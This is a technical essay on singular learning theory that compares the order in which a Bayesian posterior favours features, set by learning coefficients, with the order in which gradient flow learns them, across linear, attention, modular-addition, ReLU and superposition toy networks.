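A Bayesian posterior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. As the number of samples n grows, it comes to favour solutions with more features. The order in which it favours them depends on how much each feature lowers the loss and how much complexity it adds. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, gives a precise definition of this complexity at a minimum of the loss. The definition does not apply near saddles, where the plateaus of AGF lie.

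### The posterior and the free energy

Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(θ), a probability density over the weights that one chooses before seeing any data. Suppose that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The probability of the n observed labels is then proportional to e^(−nLₙ(θ)), where Lₙ(θ) is the average of ½‖y − f(x)‖² over the samples. Bayes' rule gives the posterior density of the weights:

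p(θ | data) ∝ e^(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ).

To compare two regions of weight space, one adds up this density over each. The free energy of a region W is the negative logarithm of the sum:

Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ, integrated over W,

where log is the natural logarithm. A region whose free energy is lower by 3 has e³ ≈ 20 times the probability.

A region can have a low free energy because its loss is low or because its prior volume is large. Suppose the loss is 0.51 everywhere in region A and 0.50 everywhere in region B, but A has 1,000 times the prior volume. With 100 samples, the lower loss multiplies B's density by only e¹ ≈ 2.7, so A is far more probable. With 1,000 samples, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so B is more probable. The two regions are equally probable at about 690 samples.

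### The learning coefficient

In a real network the loss varies within a region, and what matters is the volume of nearly optimal weights. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in the region. For small ε it has the form

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a local version for a ball around one minimum, small enough that no point in it has lower loss. Halving the tolerated error then takes λ more bits to specify the weights.

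If the minimum is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, the nearly optimal weights fill an ellipsoid whose radii shrink in proportion to √ε, so λ = d/2. In neural networks, many different weights usually compute the same function, and λ is smaller than d/2. The examples below have two weights, u and v.

| Loss near its minimum | λ | m | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | ordinary bowl |
| (1 − uv)² | ½ | 1 | linear neuron that has learned its feature |
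| u²v² | ½ | 2 | linear neuron with nothing to learn |
| u²v⁴ | ¼ | 1 | quadratic neuron with nothing to learn |

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, works through the loss u²v². This loss is zero on both axes, and the nearly optimal weights form a cross-shaped region around them. The region where the loss is below ε = 0.0001 covers about 5.6% of the square in which u and v both lie between −1 and 1. For u² + v², the share is 0.008%.

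The free energy follows from V(ε). Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum L* by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, while those within about 1/n of it contribute roughly e^(−nL*) each. The integral is therefore close to e^(−nL*) V(1/n), and its negative logarithm is

Fₙ ≈ nL* + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant.

Watanabe proved this formula under conditions that include an analytic loss, one that equals its own power series near every point. ReLU networks don't always meet this condition. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found critical points where the loss of a small network with ReLU outputs is not analytic. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n.

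### When a feature is worth its complexity

Suppose a feature lowers the loss by ΔL and raises the learning coefficient by Δλ. If we ignore the smaller terms, adding it lowers the free energy when

n ΔL > Δλ log n, or n / log n > Δλ / ΔL.

The critical sample size is the value of n at which the two sides are equal. For ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = ½, it is about 280 samples, where n/log n reaches 50. Below this size, the posterior favours the solution without the feature. The inequality also holds for n just above 1, where log n is close to zero, but the formula is not accurate for so few samples.

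In the Bayesian order, features become worthwhile from the highest to the lowest ΔL/Δλ, their loss drop per unit of added complexity, because n/log n increases once n is above e ≈ 2.7. For example, suppose the first feature has a ratio of 0.02, and the second has a loss drop of 0.03 and an added λ of 2.5, which gives a ratio of 0.012. The second feature lowers the loss three times as much as the first, but it becomes worthwhile later, at about 520 samples.

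The critical sample size depends on the assumed noise variance s², because the formula uses the squared loss divided by s². At a variance of ½, the first feature becomes worthwhile at about 120 samples instead of 280. The order stays the same because every loss drop changes by the same factor. Most of the AGF examples have noiseless targets, so there the critical sample size depends on a noise level that the analyst has to choose.

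The smaller terms can matter too. At n = 280, log log n is 1.7, while ½ log n is 2.8. The constant, which includes the prior density near each solution, can also differ between solutions. If it favours the solution without the feature by 1, the critical sample size rises from 280 to 400. The underlying difficulty, as Chen and colleagues point out, is that the free energy formula holds as n goes to infinity, but any switch between two solutions with different losses happens at a finite n.

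### Known learning coefficients

At many minima, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a change of weights alters the function. The exceptions are points where the set of optimal weights crosses itself or has a similar irregularity, such as the origin for u²v². Chen and colleagues give a regular example, a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units. In one solution, the weight vectors of five inputs form a regular pentagon, and in another, all six form a hexagon. The hexagon solution determines two more weights and one more bias, so λ is 3/2 higher, at 8.5 instead of 7.

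Counting directions also gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient of a larger region. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), this coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients in the region, which is why *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) derives upper bounds from regular points.

For two-layer linear networks, Aoyagi and Watanabe derived exact values in 2005. With M inputs, N outputs and r hidden neurons, a target of rank r has

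λ = r(M + N − r)/2.

This is half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives 6 for M = 3, N = 4 and r = 3, which agrees with the formula. The coefficient is larger if the network has more hidden neurons than it needs. For d inputs, d outputs and d hidden neurons, it is (d + r)(3d − r)/8. If d + r is odd, the coefficient is larger by ⅛ and m = 2. The values for d = 4 are as follows.

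| Rank r of the target | λ with r hidden neurons | λ with four hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

The posterior therefore penalises superfluous neurons even when they compute nothing. The table also shows that a model's complexity depends on the true rank, which is usually what one is trying to find out. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes this circularity.

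For quadratic networks, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a formula for typical solutions. With d inputs, p outputs and K neurons, and as long as K is not too large,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

Each neuron has d + p weights but only d + p − 1 effective parameters, because scaling the input weights up and the output weights down can leave the function unchanged. For modular addition, where d = 2p, the formula becomes K(3p − 1)/2.

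Cullen and colleagues treat this as a reference value because trained networks may satisfy special relations that lower λ. It also appears to be too high for one of their main experiments, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, where it gives about 80,900. The network there produces 53 outputs for each of 53² inputs, or 148,877 numbers in total. At most 148,877 independent directions can change these numbers, so the same count gives at most half that, about 74,400. Levine poses as an open problem whether the Fourier solutions have the smallest λ among all exact solutions.

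Fewer results exist for ReLU networks. Cullen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier closed-form value of λ for a network with nonlinear activations, but *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) aims to derive such values for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A single active neuron with one output has d input weights and one output weight. Rescaling the input weights against the output weight leaves the function unchanged, so only d directions in parameter space change it, and λ = d/2 if the data on the neuron's active side span all d input directions.

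### Why a saddle has no learning coefficient

The free energy formula assumes that the point whose complexity we measure has the lowest loss in its region. Chen and colleagues explicitly require each region to contain, in its interior, a point that minimizes the loss there. A saddle is never such a point, because some nearby point always has lower loss.

A single linear neuron with weights u and v and a target coefficient of 1 has the loss ½(1 − uv)², which is 0.5 at the origin. Within a distance of 0.2 from the origin, uv can be as large as 0.02, which lowers the loss to 0.48. This happens at the edge of the disc, and with 1,000 samples the posterior density there is about e^19.8, or 400 million, times the density at the centre. The disc's free energy is therefore determined mainly by points near its edge, so it depends on the chosen radius.

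Levine lists finding a suitable replacement for λ as an open problem and suggests one candidate, a two-sided exponent. It measures how fast the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks as ε goes to 0. This candidate is limited because, at the plateaus of AGF, it is at most 1 however many features the network has learned. Near a plateau, some weights have a higher loss than the saddle and others a lower one, so the weights with exactly the saddle's loss include a surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space. The weights within ε of that loss include a layer around this surface, whose thickness shrinks no faster than ε. For the single linear neuron, the exponent is 1 at the origin and ½ at the minimum, so it falls when the network learns the feature.

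### Comparing submodels

One way to avoid the problem is to remove the directions that lower the loss by fixing all dormant neurons at exactly zero, which leaves a submodel with k active features. Under AGF's assumption that the active neurons have reached a minimum of their own loss, the saddle of the full network is a minimum of this submodel, so the free energy formula applies. A linear network with whitened inputs computes the best fit with k hidden neurons at each plateau, and Martin and colleagues proved that this fit is a saddle of the full network with a direction of negative curvature.

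The calculation compares several networks of different widths, each with a prior probability, instead of the regions of one wide network. In a diagonal linear network, each added coefficient raises λ by ½, which is the value of λ for (1 − uv)². In a fully connected linear network, each new feature raises λ by less than the one before. With four inputs and four outputs, successive ranks add 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

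The posterior can skip ranks if each added feature raises λ by less than the one before. If each of the four features lowers the loss by 0.01, the first alone would lower the free energy once n/log n reaches 350. All four together lower the loss by 0.04 and raise λ by 8, so they lower the free energy once n/log n reaches 200, or at about 1,460 samples. The posterior then moves from rank 0 directly to rank 4 and doesn't favour ranks 1 to 3 at any sample size. Ranking features by ΔL/Δλ therefore requires that each feature's effect on the loss and on λ doesn't depend on which others are present. Otherwise one has to compare the free energies of whole sets of features.

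### Localized estimates

The other way is to keep the full network and restrict attention to the neighbourhood of the saddle. Lau and colleagues estimate the learning coefficient at a point θ* by drawing weights from the density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²), with β = 1/log n,

where the term with γ pulls the samples towards θ*. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the sampled weights and the loss at θ*. At minima of deep linear networks, where the exact values are known, it was accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights.

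The procedure can be run at a saddle, but its estimate no longer measures a volume exponent. For the single linear neuron at the origin with n = 1,000, nβ is about 145. If γ is twice nβ, the samples stay near the origin and the estimate is −⅓. The estimate approaches zero as γ grows. If γ is well below 145, the pull towards the origin is too weak to hold the samples, and they drift towards the minimum, where the loss is lower by 0.5. The estimate then falls towards −72. In larger networks, directions that raise the loss add positive contributions, so the total can still be positive. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at their most degenerate critical points, but the estimates still ranked the points correctly.

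Even at a minimum, a localized estimate at finite n is not exactly λ. According to *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026), estimates from the average loss and from the variance of the loss have the same limit but differ at any finite n.

A related approach replaces the loss with the distance between a network's outputs and those of the network at θ*. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby weights for which this distance is small, whether or not they fit the data. The distance is zero at θ* and never negative, so any θ* is a minimum of it. At a saddle, the resulting λ is that of a full network whose target is the function learned so far. For the four-neuron linear network, these λ values are 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8, with much smaller steps than for the submodels.

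The choice affects the critical sample size. In a diagonal linear network, a dormant neuron has λ = ½ and m = 2 under this measure, and an active one has λ = ½ and m = 1. Adding a feature therefore adds a penalty of only log log n, and a feature with a loss drop of 0.01 becomes worthwhile at about 160 samples instead of 280. The order doesn't change, because every feature in this network has the same penalty under either method. When the penalties differ, as for singular modes or group representations, the method can also affect the order. But this measure ignores the lower loss next to the saddle, so it is not the posterior probability of that neighbourhood.

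### Sample size and training time

The posterior depends on the sample size n and gradient flow on training time, so one can change in steps where the other does not. In the two-mode linear network with strengths 2 and 1, the features lower the loss by 2 and 0.5. If each feature adds ½ log n to the complexity penalty and the noise variance is 1, the posterior favours the stronger one when n/log n exceeds ¼ and the weaker one when it exceeds 1. Since n/log n is above 2.7 for every n greater than 1, the reduction in loss always outweighs the penalty for both features, even though gradient flow learns them one at a time.

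The starting weights don't correspond to a prior either. Halving α lengthens the plateaus but doesn't change any learning coefficient, and changing the prior doesn't change the path of gradient flow.

Chen and colleagues conclude that transitions in the posterior and transitions during training need not be related. The posterior can shift its probability between regions that are far apart or separated by high loss, because it doesn't have to move through the space between them. Gradient flow must follow a continuous path along which the loss never rises. Cullen and colleagues likewise decline to equate sample size with training time. A critical sample size therefore can't predict a jump time, and the two processes can agree only in the order of the features or in the solutions they pass through.

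## Calculating whether the two orders agree

AGF activates the dormant neuron whose accumulated utility reaches the threshold first. This rule has no complexity term, so it doesn't penalize features that need many weights. The posterior order depends on each feature's loss drop ΔL relative to the learning coefficient Δλ that it adds. The two orders agree only if utility ranks the features in the same way as ΔL/Δλ.

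Kunin and colleagues do not compare their order with a Bayesian one, so the comparisons below are calculations from published formulas. These calculations use the submodels that fix all dormant neurons at zero. The critical sample sizes assume label noise of variance 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Utility and loss drop of one neuron

Suppose a neuron has utility U at unit norm, and let F be its average squared output there. At norm ρ its output is ρ^κ times as large, so adding the neuron changes the loss by −ρ^κ U + ½ρ^(2κ) F. At the best norm, the loss drop is

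ΔL = U² / (2F).

If every feature has the same F, ranking by utility and ranking by loss drop give the same order. Otherwise the orders may differ, because utility does not include F. Doubling an input doubles U and quadruples F, so the neuron activates earlier but lowers the loss by the same amount as before.

In the table, v is the mean square of an input or the variance of a principal component, T is the sum of these variances, and A is the amplitude of a frequency.

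| Model | Utility proportional to | Loss drop | Added λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear, uncorrelated inputs | size of the correlation G | G²/(2v) | ½ |
| Fully connected linear, whitened inputs | mode strength σ | σ²/2 | falls by 1 with each mode |
| Linear attention with N examples | v² | ½Nv²/(T + (N + 1)v) | falls by 1 with each head |
| Modular addition | A³ | A²/p | equal if p is prime |
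| ReLU, orthonormal inputs | ‖D‖ | n‖D‖²/2 | ½ per newly fitted point |

### Modular addition

In modular addition, utility grows with the cube of the amplitude and the loss drop with its square, so both rank the frequencies in the same order. In the experiment with p = 20, each amplitude was half the previous one, so the earliest jump time grows eightfold from one frequency to the next. The value of n/log n at which the posterior starts to favor including the frequency grows only fourfold, provided that every frequency adds the same λ.

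A symmetry supports this proviso for many frequencies. Multiplying every integer modulo p by a fixed number m that has no common factor with p only relabels the integers, and addition still works because ma + mb = m(a + b). It turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency mk. Reordering the weights in the same way doesn't change any volume in weight space, so the two frequencies have the same learning coefficient. If p is prime, the symmetry connects all the frequencies. The argument is exact for a template with a single frequency, but in a template with several, the others could affect λ.

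For p = 20, the symmetry connects frequencies 1 and 3 but not 5, which shares a factor with 20. At frequency 5, the unwanted terms in 2α and 2β have frequency 10, so they alternate in sign. This allows fewer independent errors, and λ may be smaller as a result. The order of frequencies 3 and 5 would reverse only if frequency 5 added less than a quarter as much λ as frequency 3.

The size of each group of neurons also complicates the comparison. Six neurons can remove the whole loss of a frequency, as in Theorem 5.2. Multiplying out the cosines shows that three neurons can remove two thirds of it, if u and v have equal phases and the phase of w relative to the template is 0°, 120° and 240° across the three neurons. If λ grows in proportion to the number of neurons, as in the reference formula of Cullen and colleagues, the three-neuron group gives a larger loss drop per unit of λ. The posterior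 would then favour a rough fit of a frequency before an exact one. If the next frequency has more than about 71% of the amplitude of the first, the posterior would favour a rough fit of both before an exact fit of the first.

For the triangle group D₃, the two orders may agree again because the representations need different numbers of neurons. Gradient flow learns the sign representation first, although it lowers the loss by only 1/12, compared with 4/12 for the two-dimensional representation. Two quadratic neurons can compute the sign representation exactly, which gives a loss drop of 1/24 per neuron. The two-dimensional representation needs at least seven neurons, because it involves multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, which requires at least seven multiplications. The obvious construction uses 14. With exactly seven neurons, the loss drop per neuron would be 1/21, and the posterior would favour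 the two-dimensional representation first. With more than eight, the posterior would favour the sign representation first, as gradient flow does.

### Linear attention and whitened linear networks

In linear attention, utility and loss drop both increase with the variance of the principal component. With variances of 2 and 1 and ten examples per sequence, the component with variance 2 has four times the utility and 2.2 times the loss drop of the other.

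Each later head adds less to λ, though. With inputs of dimension d, r active heads compute a d × d matrix of rank r, so λ = r(2d − r)/2, as in a linear network with d inputs and d outputs. For d = 2, the first head adds 1.5 and the second only 0.5. The loss drops are 0.8 and 0.36, so the second head has the higher ratio of loss drop to added λ, and the posterior moves from no heads directly to two. Gradient flow instead has a long plateau at the one-head solution. The posterior would favour one head at some sample size only if the first loss drop were more than three times the second, which in this example requires a variance ratio of about 2.6 or more. In ten dimensions, the first loss drop needs to be only 12% larger than the second.

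The same happens in fully connected linear networks with whitened inputs. All maps of a given rank have the same λ, so the posterior favours the one with the lowest loss. That map contains the strongest modes, which gradient flow also learns first. But with four inputs and four outputs, the posterior favours rank 1 at some sample size only if the second mode is less than about 85% as strong as the first. With strengths of 2 and 1.9, for example, gradient flow visits rank 1 briefly, between accelerated times 0.50 and 0.53, but the posterior never favours it.

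### Two inputs on different scales

In a diagonal linear network, the scale of the inputs can reverse the order. For example, suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs, a wide one with mean square 4 and a narrow one with mean square 1. The target has coefficient 0.1 on the wide input and 0.25 on the narrow one.

| | Wide input | Narrow input |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.4 | 0.25 |
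| Jump in accelerated time | 2.5 | 4 |
| Loss drop | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| Critical sample size | about 120 | about 68 |

Gradient flow learns the wide input first because its correlation with the target is larger. The posterior includes the narrow input first because it lowers the loss more, and each input adds the same ½ to λ. Between about 68 and 120 samples, the posterior favours the solution that uses only the narrow input, which gradient flow never visits. Gradient flow lingers at the solution that uses only the wide input, which the posterior doesn't favour at any sample size.

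Gradient flow ranks uncorrelated inputs by |β|v, where β is an input's coefficient and v is its mean square, while the posterior ranks them by β²v. If the wide input has a mean square of 4 and the narrow input has a mean square of 1, the two orders conflict when the narrow input's |β| is between two and four times the wide input's.

These calculations use the population loss. With 68 samples, noise gives the estimated correlation a standard error of about 0.24 for the wide input and 0.12 for the narrow one, while the true correlations differ by only 0.15. In roughly 30% of samples of this size, the narrow input would have the larger estimated correlation, and a network trained on such a sample would learn that input first. The two orders therefore tend to disagree at this sample size, but they do so reliably only with several hundred samples or more.

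Standardizing the inputs removes the conflict. Dividing the wide input by 2 gives it a mean square of 1 and doubles its coefficient to 0.2. The correlations are then 0.2 for the wide input and 0.25 for the narrow one, so the narrow input jumps first, at time 4, and the wide one follows at time 5. The loss drops are still 0.02 and 0.031. λ is also unchanged, because rescaling a weight multiplies the volumes in λ's definition by a constant. Only the constant term of the free energy changes, through the prior. The units of measurement therefore affect the activation order but not, for large n, the Bayesian order.

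A similar effect occurs in networks that combine data from different kinds of sensors. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) studies such a network with weights that start near zero. The network first visits a stationary point where it uses only one kind of data. The statistics of the dataset determine which kind, and it isn't necessarily the one that lowers the loss more. In a toy task, the network learned one kind first although the other lowered the loss more. According to the paper, this effect, already known as superficial modality preference, can lead a model to overfit the kind of data it learns faster.

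### Testing Conjecture 4.1 on the same numbers

The same numbers illustrate the gap in Conjecture 4.1 when the modes rank differently by singular value σ and by eigenvalue μ. If each input has its own output, with targets 0.1x₁ for the wide input and 0.25x₂ for the narrow one, then the wide mode has σ = 0.4 and μ = 0.04, and the narrow mode has σ = 0.25 and μ = 0.0625. According to the conjecture, the network computes only the narrow mode after the first jump.

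If the starting weights give each mode its own hidden direction, the exact solution is known. Each mode grows independently, and the wide mode jumps first.

| | First jump | Loss after it | Second jump | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, aligned weights | 2.5 | 0.031 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Conjecture 4.1 | 2.5 | 0.020 | 3.4 | 0 |

The conjecture combines the jump time of the wide mode with the loss drop of the narrow mode. It then predicts the second jump too early, because it uses a singular value of 0.4, which belongs to the mode the network has already learned.

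None of the stated assumptions excludes this case. The matrices have full rank and distinct singular values, as Kunin and colleagues require. In Appendix D they also assume that the dormant vectors keep their ranking between rounds, but here only one dormant vector remains after the first jump, so its ranking can't change. They then argue that the conjecture holds when Σxx and ΣyxᵀΣyx commute, as they do here. The argument relies on the claim that projecting out the first k output directions leaves the smallest singular values of Σyx. This is true only if σ and μ give the modes the same order. In the example, the projection leaves the larger singular value. Assuming that the two orders agree would repair the argument.

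Random starting weights would probably give the same result. After the network has learned the wide mode, the narrow mode can grow along the hidden direction that the wide mode already uses or along a new one. Linearizing gradient flow around this saddle gives a growth rate of about 0.04 along the existing direction and 0.25 along the new one. The narrow mode therefore grows along the new direction, and the network goes from the wide mode to both modes without ever computing the best rank-one map.

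A small correlation between the inputs would make the conjecture hold as α → 0, but the effect could be unobservable in practice. With a covariance of 0.01, the first active vector drifts to the best rank-one map at the slower of these rates, which takes about 80 units of ordinary time. The narrow mode escapes along the new hidden direction after about 1.5 ln(1/α) units, so the drift would finish first only for α below roughly 10⁻²³.

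The conjecture's prediction also resembles the Bayesian order, because among maps of the same rank the posterior gives the most weight to the best one. If the conjecture held for all data, the two orders could differ only where the posterior skips a rank. In this example, the first mode adds 1.5 to λ and the second adds 0.5, so the posterior skips rank 1, moving from rank 0 to rank 2 at about 210 samples.

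### ReLU neurons that cost different amounts

On orthonormal inputs, the first ReLU neuron to activate is always the one that lowers the loss most. However, the neurons do not all increase λ by the same amount, because each newly fitted point adds ½ to it.

To make the sample size meaningful, suppose the N inputs stay fixed and we observe each one repeatedly with fresh label noise. Fitting a point with label y lowers the loss by y²/(2N) and adds ½ to λ, regardless of how the network groups the points into neurons. As the sample size grows, the posterior therefore shifts to solutions that fit more points, in order of decreasing |y|.

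The order in gradient flow depends on whole groups of points. Suppose there are 11 points, and one neuron covers ten points with label 1 while another covers only the remaining point, which has label 3. The first neuron has ‖D‖ = √10/11 and jumps at time 3.5, and the second has ‖D‖ = 3/11 and jumps at 3.7. The posterior favours fitting the single point even with very few observations, but favours fitting the other ten only at about 41 observations. The large group comes first in gradient flow because utility adds up over points, but later under the posterior because the posterior penalises each point fitted.

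### Growth carried over from earlier saddles

Even when all features cost the same, a neuron can activate early because it had already grown before another neuron fitted part of its target. In the earlier example of four points with labels 4, 3, 2 and 2.5, the algorithm of Town and colleagues first activates neuron A, which fits points 1 and 2, then neuron B, which fits point 3, and finally neuron C, which fits point 4.

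The posterior fits the points in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, because point 4 has a larger label than point 3. If the label noise has variance 100, the critical numbers of observations are about 120, 240, 380 and 650. After A activates, B and C each add ½ to λ, but C lowers the loss by 0.78 and B by only 0.5. Gradient flow still activates B first because B carries over its earlier growth, and without that growth the two orders would agree.

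Conflicts of this kind do not depend on the input scale, so standardizing the inputs can't remove them.

### Starting weights

In the limit α → 0 with κ = 2, small differences in starting size don't affect the activation order, but differences in the power of α do. In the two-input example, if the weights of the wide input start at α² instead of α, its neuron must accumulate twice as much utility and jumps at time 5, after the narrow input's neuron. The activation order then agrees with the Bayesian order, although neither the data nor the posterior has changed.

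For κ = 3, ordinary random starting weights can change the order. A quadratic neuron with an unfavourable starting direction can take so long to turn that a feature with half the correlation activates first. In modular addition, when the phases match, the network learns a weaker frequency before a stronger one if the weaker frequency's largest starting component is larger by a factor of more than the cube of the amplitude ratio. If the amplitudes differ by 10%, a starting component about 33% larger is enough, so even a wide network may learn the two frequencies in the wrong order.

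In the extreme case, one-hot encoding with a prime p, all frequencies have the same utility and loss drop and, by the symmetry argument, the same λ. They therefore all enter the posterior at the same sample size, but the order in which gradient flow learns them depends on the random seed.

### Features that the early gradient cannot see

A feature with zero utility cannot activate, even if it will be useful later. Kunin and colleagues note that in diagonal networks only a coefficient with a nonzero gradient can become active. Features with nonzero utility from the start therefore have an advantage.

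For example, suppose three inputs each have variance 1. Inputs 1 and 2 have correlation 0.5, and input 3 is uncorrelated with both. The target is x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃. At the start, the correlation of input 2 with the target is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the contribution from input 1 cancels its own.

Input 1 has a correlation of 0.75 with the target and activates at time 1.33. Input 2 is then correlated with the residual, at −0.375, but it starts with zero accumulated utility and takes another 2.67 units of time, so it activates at time 4. Input 3 accumulates utility at a rate of 0.3 from the start and activates at time 3.33.

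Once input 1 is active, however, adding input 2 lowers the loss by 0.094 and adding input 3 lowers it by 0.045. The posterior starts to include input 2 at about 14 samples and input 3 at about 41. All inputs are standardized, so this example also shows that standardizing is not enough to make the two orders agree when inputs are correlated.

The delay can be much longer in a nonlinear network, where an invisible feature may have a higher order κ. One example is a network of tanh neurons with two independent standard normal inputs and the target 0.01x₁ + x₂³ − 3x₂. The cubic part is uncorrelated with x₂, so its leading term in the utility has κ = 4, while the linear part has κ = 2. With α = 0.01, the escape time formulas give about 460 units of ordinary time for the linear feature and about 1,900 for the cubic one. With α = 0.001, they give about 690 and 190,000.

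The linear feature lowers the loss by only 0.00005, while a single tanh neuron can lower it by up to about 0.3 by fitting the cubic part. Even if the linear feature added only ½ to λ, it would take more than 100,000 samples for the posterior to include it, and far fewer for the posterior to include the cubic feature.

### When the orders agree

The activation order matches the Bayesian order if features with higher utility always lower the loss more, all features increase λ by the same amount, and head starts don't matter. Since ΔL = U²/(2F), the loss drop rises with utility as long as F doesn't grow proportionally as fast as U², for example when F is the same for all features. The increases in λ can also differ, as long as ΔL/Δλ still rises with utility, as may happen for D₃.

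Head starts stop mattering if κ = 2, all neurons start at the same scale α, α is close to zero, and learning one feature doesn't change the utility or the loss drop of another. For κ = 3, the network also needs enough neurons, and the utilities must be far enough apart that no random head start can make up the difference.

A diagonal linear network with uncorrelated, standardized inputs meets all these conditions. Modular addition with a prime p and well-separated amplitudes nearly meets them, apart from possible rough fits with three neurons. Most other models fail at least one condition for some data. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that violates them can still learn its features in the Bayesian order, as changing the starting scale for the wide input shows.

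## Experiments that sample the posterior and follow training

The disagreements in the previous section come from calculations. One could test them directly by training a nonlinear two-layer network from small weights, recording the order in which it learns its features, and then sampling the posterior of the same network at growing sample sizes. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done both. The nearest recent work, by Cullen and colleagues, tracks an estimate of the learning coefficient through training on modular addition, but doesn't record the order in which the network learns its Fourier features. The closest experiment is still a 2023 one in which Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and followed training in one small network, but did not start training from small weights.

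### Six inputs in a plane

The network is a Toy Model of Superposition, a type of autoencoder that researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. It has six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs, and it learns to reproduce its input:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Both layers share the weights W. Each input i has a column Wᵢ, a vector in the plane. Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1.

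When input j has the value x, output i is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ x + bᵢ). It should equal x if i = j and zero otherwise. Vectors at an angle of 90° or more don't interfere, because the ReLU removes negative products. A square of four unit vectors with zero biases therefore reproduces four inputs exactly and loses the other two. With five or six vectors, some angles are below 90°, so negative biases have to suppress the interference, and these biases distort the outputs slightly.

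Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss. An input without a vector can only have a constant output, and the best constant is 1/12, the input's average value. Each polygon therefore has variants in which unused outputs have this positive bias.

| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square, one positive bias | about 5 (estimate) | 0.104 |
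| Pentagon | 7 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.048 |

The value for the hexagon is 8.5, half of 17, because rotating all the vectors together is the only way to change its 18 parameters without changing the function.

### Where the posterior switches

According to the free energy formula, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon once 0.0206n exceeds 1.5 log n plus a constant. Chen and colleagues estimated the constant from the prior. The hexagon has longer vectors and larger biases, so its density under a standard normal prior is lower, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. This puts the predicted switch at 601 samples, compared with about 445 without the constant.

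They tested this by sampling weights from the posterior at a range of sample sizes. For each size they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they kept 3,000 weight settings from six Markov chains combined. They classified each setting by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The hexagon overtook the pentagon at a sample size between 600 and 700.

The likelihood printed in the paper has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the loss in the formula does not. With the factor, the predicted switch would come at about 1,300 samples. The sampler probably left the factor out, since the prediction without it matches the result.

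The agreement also holds only for a limited range of sample sizes n. Below about n = 400, many sampled weights weren't close to any known polygon. At n = 4,000, the chains mostly stayed in the solution where they had started, so the proportions reflected the starting points. With five inputs instead of six, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon, as predicted. With four inputs, the square has zero loss and dominated the posterior at every n.

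### Estimating the learning coefficient of a checkpoint

Chen and colleagues measured complexity during training with the estimator of Lau and colleagues, which samples weights around a point and compares their average loss with the loss at that point. At inverse temperature β = 1/log n, the average of nLₙ over the samples has the same leading terms as the free energy, nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n, where λ is the measure of complexity. Subtracting nLₙ(θ*) and dividing by log n therefore gives an estimate of λ.

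The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards θ* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the method works for large networks. For deep linear networks, the estimates were accurate whether θ* was an exact minimum or one found by training. Lau and colleagues also applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate. The exact values for this network are unknown, so they could only compare its estimates with one another.

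The step size, the strength of the pull and the number of steps all need tuning. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and tuning it can take a lot of work when the true value is unknown. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) gives an example using a small network with squared ReLU activations. The estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 with settings tuned for this network, but 157 ± 57 with settings taken from another network. For a single dead unit, no setting gave a positive estimate.

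Estimates can also be too low in simple models. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials to 500 data points and obtained estimates below half the degree, the value he expected. The reason may be that high powers hardly affect the output over most of the input interval. He suggested instead that restricting the inputs to an interval makes different coefficients give the same function, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. At the highest degrees, around 1,000, there were also more coefficients than data points.

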